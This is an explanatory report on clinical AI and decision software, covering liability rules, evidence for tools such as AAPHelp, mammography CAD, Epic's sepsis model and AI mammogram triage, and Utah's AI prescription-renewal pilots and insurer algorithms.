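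Federal device law gives doctors a reason to check the software that advises them. Under a 2016 statute, some of this software is not a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in revised guidance that it would generally not enforce device requirements on otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. More tools can now reach doctors without FDA review, on the assumption that doctors will catch their errors. If a doctor misses an error, the patient's lawyer can use that assumption to argue that the doctor was negligent.

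Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule has also required hospitals and doctors who receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient-care decision tools use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't ban these factors. It covers paper scores as well as AI, so it applies to CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds a point for female sex. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but left the duty to check decision tools in place.

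Some states have written the doctor's responsibility into law. Texas lets clinicians use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them. Utah has instead relaxed some rules for pilot programs in which AI renews prescriptions.

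European law is putting more of the risk on manufacturers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive on product liability, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective system won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes it too difficult to prove a defect or its role in the injury, a court may presume it if the patient shows it is likely. The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after that date, and national law still governs doctors' negligence. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help people sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

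The American Medical Association (AMA) wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under its policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. If a hospital or insurer makes doctors use an AI system and this keeps them from reducing the risk, the AMA wants the hospital or insurer to bear the liability. This policy protects the AMA's members, but it also matches liability to authority better than current American law does. It is reasonable to hold doctors responsible for a system's advice when they can override it, but otherwise they have little means of preventing the harm.

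### Courts followed the doctors

Authority mostly shifted to rules first, and malpractice law followed. Doctors in Canada adopted the ankle and neck rules without legal protection, and Maine's doctors had legal protection but hardly used it. *Evidence-Based Medicine and the Law* observes that courts, like clinicians, have been slow to apply guidelines. We would expect this when the standard of care depends on custom, because a court can't treat a rule as customary until many doctors use it.

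Legislators and regulators sometimes acted first, without waiting for juries to change what doctors do. They decided who gets a liver transplant, and they limited patients' ability to sue bystanders who use defibrillators.

Once a rule is common, malpractice law can make it harder to abandon. Tobia and colleagues expect this to happen with AI, because people's idea of a reasonable doctor depends partly on what they think most doctors do. If hospitals make AI advice routine for reasons of cost or speed, doctors who reject it will increasingly have to explain why, even if nobody has shown that accepting it helps patients.

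## Computer aids that stalled, and aids that spread without proof

Hospitals sometimes start using a tool routinely before anyone has shown that it helps patients, and sometimes drop one that seems to work. A program from Leeds diagnosed abdominal pain better than senior doctors in 1971, yet few hospitals kept it. American radiologists ran detection software on most screening mammograms for years, although large studies found no benefit. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alert that did badly when outside researchers tested it.

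### Diagnosing abdominal pain by Bayes' rule

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program called AAPHelp to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Surgeons have to decide quickly whether to operate on patients with such pain, because an inflamed appendix can burst, but many of these patients don't need surgery. A doctor recorded the symptoms and signs on a structured paper form, and someone typed them into a computer. The program then printed a probability for each disease on its list. Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*, say the first computer used for this weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to make a diagnosis.

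The program used Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a disease with each new finding. Among one year's admissions at Leeds, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had pain with no serious cause, so the starting odds of appendicitis against harmless pain were 85/149, or 0.57. The percentages below are invented.

| Finding | Patients with appendicitis who have it | Patients with harmless pain who have it | Ratio |
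|---|---|---|---|
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Muscles tense when the doctor presses | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| No appetite | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |

For a patient with all three findings, the odds become 0.57 × 4 × 3.5 × 1.6, or about 12.8 to 1. If these were the only two possible diagnoses, the probability of appendicitis would be 93%. Multiplying in this way is valid only if the findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If they tend to occur together, the program counts some of the evidence twice and the probability comes out too extreme.

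In 1971, de Dombal's team compared the program with the doctors treating 304 patients. The program's top diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Surgeons performed more than 20 unnecessary operations and delayed surgery for six patients with appendicitis. Following the program would have led to six unnecessary operations and no delays.

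The doctors also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks found that the share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended in August 1972. They suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of collecting information for a computer.

### How much the computer added

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan and colleagues tested the system at eight British hospitals with 16,737 patients. Most of the doctors making the first diagnosis were junior.

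| | Before the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Appendix burst before surgery, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors of management | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could be due to chance. Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Before the system was introduced, they recorded no diagnosis for 14% of patients, which counted as an error. That share fell to about 2%.

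At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups to see which parts of the system helped. Doctors who used only the paper form improved from 45.7% correct to 56.7%. Those who also had a computer reached 64.8%, and when doctors received feedback on their performance as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form alone produced 11 of the 19 percentage points gained with the form and computer together.

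Wong and colleagues conclude that better data collection and other changes in the doctors' work mattered more than the computer's advice. The original analysis supports a weaker claim, since Adams and colleagues credited the forms and the computers about equally. Wong and colleagues also call the study randomised, but Adams and colleagues say only that they "divided" the doctors into groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

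### Why AAPHelp faded

By 1986, AAPHelp had been validated in new hospitals and had better evidence of its impact than most tools get, though mainly from before-and-after comparisons. It failed because it didn't fit the way doctors worked. Where the researchers encouraged doctors to use the computer, doctors ran it themselves in 44.5% of cases, and research assistants ran it in another 29.6%. Three in ten of the users who answered a survey said it took too much time when they were busy.

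Most hospitals had no research assistant to help. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987, and *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) reports that only two still used it routinely after 12 months. A hospital could also keep much of the benefit by using the form without the computer. Ultrasound and CT later let doctors look at the appendix directly, so they had less need for a probability based on symptoms.

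The program also needed upkeep. Its accuracy dropped when doctors in Copenhagen tried it, and the Leeds team responded by adding patients from more countries. The version used in the eight British hospitals drew on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. It matched the final diagnosis in 68% of the cases that doctors ran through it. That was well below the 92% at Leeds in 1971, although the doctors in the eight hospitals skipped some obvious cases.

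At a Scottish hospital, the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, ending below the average for resident doctors. Wong and colleagues present this as an early case of data drift, in which a tool loses accuracy because patients change or doctors record them differently. But one of them, Susan Clamp, worked on the original system and recalls that doctors gradually stopped using it for obvious cases. A program that receives only difficult cases will be right less often even if nothing else changes, so drift may explain only part of the fall.

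### Paying for a second look at mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. The radiologist is supposed to read the images first, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA approved the first system, ImageChecker, in 1998.

Early studies showed that the software could find cancers that radiologists had missed. Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Most of a panel of radiologists would have recalled the woman in 115 cases, and the software marked the cancer in 77% of those cases. Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey (2001) used the software on 12,860 screening mammograms. Radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and another eight after seeing the software's marks.

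Neither study showed that CAD improved screening in ordinary practice. A radiologist who knows that software will check the images may read them less carefully the first time, which would make the software's contribution look larger. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists also dismissed about 97% of the marks, so a radiologist could easily overlook a useful mark among the false ones.

Medicare began paying extra for CAD in 2001, after Congress changed the payment rules for mammography. Vijay Rao and colleagues (2010) found that radiologists used it for 39% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008.

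By then there was evidence against CAD. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American screening centres, seven of which had started using it. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD to 130,000 read without it.

| | Fenton: seven centres, before → after CAD | Lehman: without CAD → with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% | 87.3% → 85.3% |
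| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, specificity fell, producing about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 mammograms. Detection rose by one cancer per 20,000 mammograms, an increase that could be due to chance.

Lehman's study also found no gain from CAD, though its mammograms were digital and dated from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was familiar. This largely answers any objection that Fenton's centres used film and that their radiologists were still learning to use the software. Among radiologists in Lehman's study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with it. Some may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, though the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD.

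CAD did better in a British trial that compared one reader using CAD with two readers, the normal practice in British screening. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with CAD detected 198 of 227 cancers and two readers detected 199, but the single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%). British screening continued to use two readers. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, CAD was added to the normal reading and saved no work.

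American centres received the extra payment for running the software, whatever the radiologist did with the marks. The payment therefore led centres to use the software, but radiologists deferred to it very little. Evidence of the software's impact was missing, and centres had little financial reason to ask for it. Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017, when it included the software in the price of a mammogram. Deep-learning systems have since been replacing the older software.

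### A sepsis alert bundled with the medical record

Sepsis kills many hospital patients, and early antibiotics can save some of them. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's records.

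A hospital with Epic's records software could turn on the model without buying and connecting another company's product. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic also financially rewarded hospitals for adopting certain algorithms, including this one. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, and few people outside the company could check how well it worked.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a validation of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. They found a c-statistic of 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

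The alerts were of little use. The model flagged about 6,900 hospital stays, and 843 of them, or one in eight, involved sepsis. Doctors gave antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of those cases, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert might have helped.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model looked accurate mainly after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.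 Before treatment, its c-statistic was 0.47, no better than chance.

Epic replied that the 2021 study ignored the "fine tuning" a hospital should do before using the model, according to MedCity News (2021). It also cited a Colorado study in which the model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. The reply has some merit, because the model's accuracy did vary between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. But Epic's reply also implies that hospitals should not have used the model without local testing, and many did.

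The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients hospitals treated. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) found that at 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis that also found a marked loss of accuracy as patients changed. The original model had spread without adequate outside validation, and its fixed formula made it hard to maintain afterwards.

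### What the second version fixed

In 2022, Epic released a new model that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before using it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version to their own patients. They set the thresholds so that each version caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

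| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model was better at every site, but at least three in four flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in that period. With those cases included, the model caught about 42% of all cases there, although doctors may already have been treating many of the patients it could not score.

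Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians its scores. Its c-statistic ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. It was 0.89 by the definition Epic had trained the model on. That figure did not fall when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, so the new model had largely overcome the old one's worst fault, its weaker performance before doctors acted.

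The 0.89 still overstates the model's performance. About two-thirds of these patients visited the emergency department and went home, and most of them were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the c-statistic was 0.75. At a threshold that balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model flagged about one patient in five, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. The typical warning came 3.4 hours ahead.

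Many hospitals have not switched to the better version, and a model built into the records system keeps running until someone decides to replace it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new model and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Neither 2026 evaluation measured whether patients did better with the new model. The evidence for the original model is mixed. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on that model. However, the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis find more mild cases, which lowers the recorded death rate even if no more patients survive.

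A small randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) is more convincing. It tested Epic's alert in a Cleveland emergency department, where the alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the alert, compared with 3.0 hours without it. This suggests that even a mediocre model can speed up treatment if its alert reaches someone whose job is to act on it.

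Studies of rival systems have reported fewer deaths, but their designs were weaker. For TREWS, an alert system tested in more than 590,000 patient encounters, researchers found that deaths were 18.7% lower in relative terms when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the alert's effect. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis deaths fell 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving a deep-learning alert, but that was a before-and-after comparison.

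*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured patients' outcomes or treatment, not just accuracy. One was a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it.

Who receives an alert may matter as much as which model produces it. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey set up another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, to notify the hospital's emergency team automatically, so bedside staff didn't have to decide whether to call. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18% reduction in mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) more cautiously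 describes an association and notes that emergency teams were called more often. In the 2005 Australian trial of such teams, by contrast, staff had to call the team themselves and often didn't.

The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a trial of an alert based on a score simple enough to work out by hand. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) had 45 wards in Saudi hospitals switch on an electronic alert in random order. The alert used qSOFA, which checks only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was roughly 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment.

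## Where AI systems already hold clinical authority

The nurse, doctor or pharmacist who receives a sepsis alert decides what to do next. Other AI systems now make part of a decision. In some American clinics, software reads photographs of the eye without a doctor. In a large Swedish trial, an AI score determined how many radiologists looked at each mammogram. Utah is testing AI systems that renew prescriptions, and insurers use algorithms in deciding which treatments to pay for. Of these systems, the mammogram score has the best evidence, and insurers have published very little about their algorithms.

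### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. Many miss them, partly because an exam usually means a separate appointment with a specialist. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff photograph the patient's eyes during an ordinary visit, and the software reports whether the patient should see a specialist or be tested again in a year.

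Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested an AI test for diabetic eye disease on 900 patients at ten American primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above minimums set before the study began. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) later randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either the AI test at their clinic or the usual referral. Within six months, all of the AI group had an eye exam, compared with 22% of the others. But only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result saw a specialist, and the trial did not measure patients' sight.

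Payment followed approval. The AMA, which maintains the billing codes American doctors use, introduced one for this kind of test in 2021, and Medicare set a national price the next year. Yet Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only 15,097 claims under the code by June 2023 in a large insurance database. The database doesn't include every claim, but that number is small for a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes.

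Medicare's payment for the older mammography software had a much larger effect, probably in large part because that software ran on images that centres were already taking. A clinic that wants the eye test has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time in the visit.

In clinics that use the software, it decides what the photographs show. As with the public defibrillator, no expert is present to disagree, but the patient's doctor can still refer her to a specialist after a normal result.

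### Fewer readers for most mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring images. Radiologists still decided which women to recall.

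Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the numbers of cancers and readings, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*. The trial's two groups were almost the same size.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
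| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Specificity was the same in both groups. The 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the rate did not rise, which is what the trial set out to check. That rate matters more than the number of cancers found at screening, because screening also detects some cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 23 had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules, and some of those would never have spread.

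The AI's score determines how many people read an image, but its marks on the image are only advice to those readers. Using the score saves work because most women's images no longer need a second reader. American hospitals usually use only one reader per image, so they can't expect the same saving.

Some hospitals had adopted AI before these results were available. In 2023, Capio S:t Göran in Stockholm began using software in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Karin Dembrower and colleagues had already found, in a study of 55,581 women there, that one radiologist with AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

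### Prescription renewals in Utah

American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, and in January 2026 it allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) says the state will not take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the terms. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

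Doctronic's system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances and injections, but it includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, which many patients take because of their CHA2DS2-VASc score.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or label. The software compares the prescription with a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients pay $4 per renewal.

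Utah has since approved other pilots. Legion Health's system renews some psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's goes further because it can start a treatment, although only with acne creams and similar products, chosen from a fixed set of treatment plans. All three companies begin with a doctor checking every case and then reduce the checks:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
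| Doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly sample | Weekly sample |

Nolla's pilot runs until October 2027, and two more, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three newer pilots could end with AI providing medication or care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

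### What Doctronic's first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, its percentages work out as follows:

- The software recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor to review them wanted more information in about 65 cases.
- A second doctor looked at those 65 and would have renewed most of them, leaving about 22 that neither doctor accepted.
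- The software passed the other 280 requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about 87.

The state reports this as 91% agreement with the first doctor and 97% with at least one of the two. The 97% is generous because second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, and they might have disagreed with some of the other 655. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

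Legion has to meet a stricter test than Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's system would fail that test by either of its figures. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists the same measure as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

Doctronic has also cited a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans. The company's own scientists found this in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

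About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and that outside testers had found weaknesses someone could exploit. The absence of reported incidents is only partly reassuring because, by the rule of three, 250 patients without serious harm would still be compatible with a true rate of serious harm of 1.2%. In Fortune (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that even a small error rate can cause real harm when a system handles many patients.

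Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. Under the agreement, that phase ends after 250 patients, so either few patients had used the service or the phase had lasted longer than planned. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic applies the 250-patient threshold separately to each class of drug, which could explain the delay.

### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

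The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot from the news and, in April 2026, asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was a good reply for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot.

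The board's chair, Alan Smith, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that a blood thinner that was safe when a doctor prescribed it can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. He says patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months.

Doctronic's system sees which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed but usually not the patient's laboratory results or hospital notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness. The office still decided against requiring access to full records, because about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might lose the service. It proposed instead encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video visit.

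The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for blood thinners. Patients would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. Utah has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat. The objections therefore changed the pilot but did not stop it. The office and the board have set up a joint working group.

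The federal position is less clear. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The same question applies to Doctronic, whose executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought FDA permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

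### Algorithms that decide what insurers pay for

Insurers can hold authority over treatment through prior authorisation. A doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment, so payment depends on meeting the insurer's criteria. Traditional Medicare rarely used prior authorisation until January 2026, when a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

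CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set out the design in a *Federal Register* notice in July 2025. Private companies use AI and clinicians to check requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor may skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

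The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. CMS can audit them, but they still have a financial reason to refuse coverage. The coverage criteria are public, as they are for the heart device covered only for patients with a minimum CHA2DS2-VASc score. But a doctor can calculate that score before applying, whereas they can't easily predict how a company's software will interpret a patient's notes.

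Private insurers had already gone further. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued in 2023, alleging that the company relied on the algorithm to cut off care and that 90% of its decisions were wrong. The company said the tool only guided staff and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, under which clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

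The 90% figure came from denials that patients had appealed, so it doesn't measure the error rate for all patients. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and won 81.7% of those appeals. With so many appeals succeeding, the plans likely also wrongly refused many patients who never appealed, even though people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

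### Whether a person really checks

Since 2024, Medicare has required its private plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and it has told them that an algorithm's prediction alone can't justify ending care. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified clinician to make any denial based on medical need. These rules assume that the person who signs a denial has considered the case.

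ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software used a simple rule that checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which the company would pay for a given test. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests. At naviHealth, according to STAT, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by the company's algorithm, nH Predict. Employees were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but they risked their jobs if they did so often.

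By comparison, Doctronic's doctors questioned 9% of the renewals they reviewed, before any drug reached the patient. In the second phase, a doctor reviews each case only after the pharmacy has the prescription, so the review can improve the software but may come too late for the patient. In the third, at least 90% of renewals get no review by a doctor. The agreement also protects clinicians who serve only as the "named prescriber" and have no contact with the patient, so a doctor's name can appear on a prescription that no doctor has considered. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the legislator behind the law praised a principle of "doctor, not device", which is hard to reconcile with the later phases.

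The state's best defence is that clinicians give ordinary renewals little attention too. Its memorandum describes covering clinicians working through queues of requests with limited review of recent tests, though the state acknowledges that good national data are lacking. If that is right, the system may ask patients more questions than many of them are asked now. But the agreement's benchmarks don't compare these patients with those who renew their drugs in the usual way, so the pilot can't show which method is safer.

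In Utah and at the insurers, software may approve a request by itself, but refusals go to a person. For insurers, this protects patients, because a wrong approval mostly costs money. In Utah, a wrong approval can give someone a dangerous drug, and no doctor would catch the error in time.

### A scale for autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. At A0 the system gives information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares actions, such as orders, and a person must authorise each one. At A3 it acts within set limits without that authorisation, and at A4 it manages care and adapts over time. Liu and Liu apply the scale to each task separately because one product can perform several.

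Compared with the four levels of authority used for decision rules, the systems above come out roughly like this:

| Task | Level of authority | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading eye photographs | Decision | A3 |
| Choosing the number of mammogram readers | Decision | A3 |
| Marking suspicious spots on a mammogram | Advice | A1 |
| Utah renewals, first phase | Advice | A2 |
| Utah renewals, later phases | Decision, if it approves | A3 |
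| Insurer's algorithm, with a person signing refusals | Condition, if the person follows it | A1 or A2 |

Defaults and conditions have no fixed place on the autonomy scale. A default that takes effect unless someone objects would be A3 if software carried it out, because nobody authorises the individual case. Insurers' algorithms are harder to place. Liu and Liu classify a system mainly by who authorises and carries out the action, and describe its influence on the decision separately. An algorithm that staff are afraid to contradict can therefore stay at A1 even though it determines what happens to thousands of patients.

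Liu and Liu partly address this problem by requiring that authorisation at A2 be informed and specific to the case, which an authorisation given in 1.2 seconds can't be. A regulator using the scale would still need to know how often reviewers disagree with the software, how long they spend and what happens to those who disagree. Liu and Liu also stress that more autonomy is optional, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

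### Should physicians stay at the centre?

*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a framework that the American Medical Association published in August with the Digital Medicine Society. The framework accepts that individual tasks will change but treats clinical judgment, human connection and responsible use of technology as physicians' lasting duties. Whyte argued that patients with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

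An opinion piece in *JAMA* that same week, co-written by the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, argued the opposite. Emanuel and his co-authors think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas by 2030, and warn that keeping a doctor involved could make results worse.

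Both positions are too general to settle who should renew a prescription. The AMA represents physicians whose work is at stake, and its case rests partly on a definition of medicine that would hold no matter how accurate AI became. But an AI's success at a task in a study doesn't show that it is safe for patients without supervision, and Utah's pilot has not yet provided evidence that it is. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) suggest a middle course in which AI acts alone on some cases and supports clinicians on the rest. The Swedish trial tested a cautious version of this, with a radiologist still reading every mammogram.

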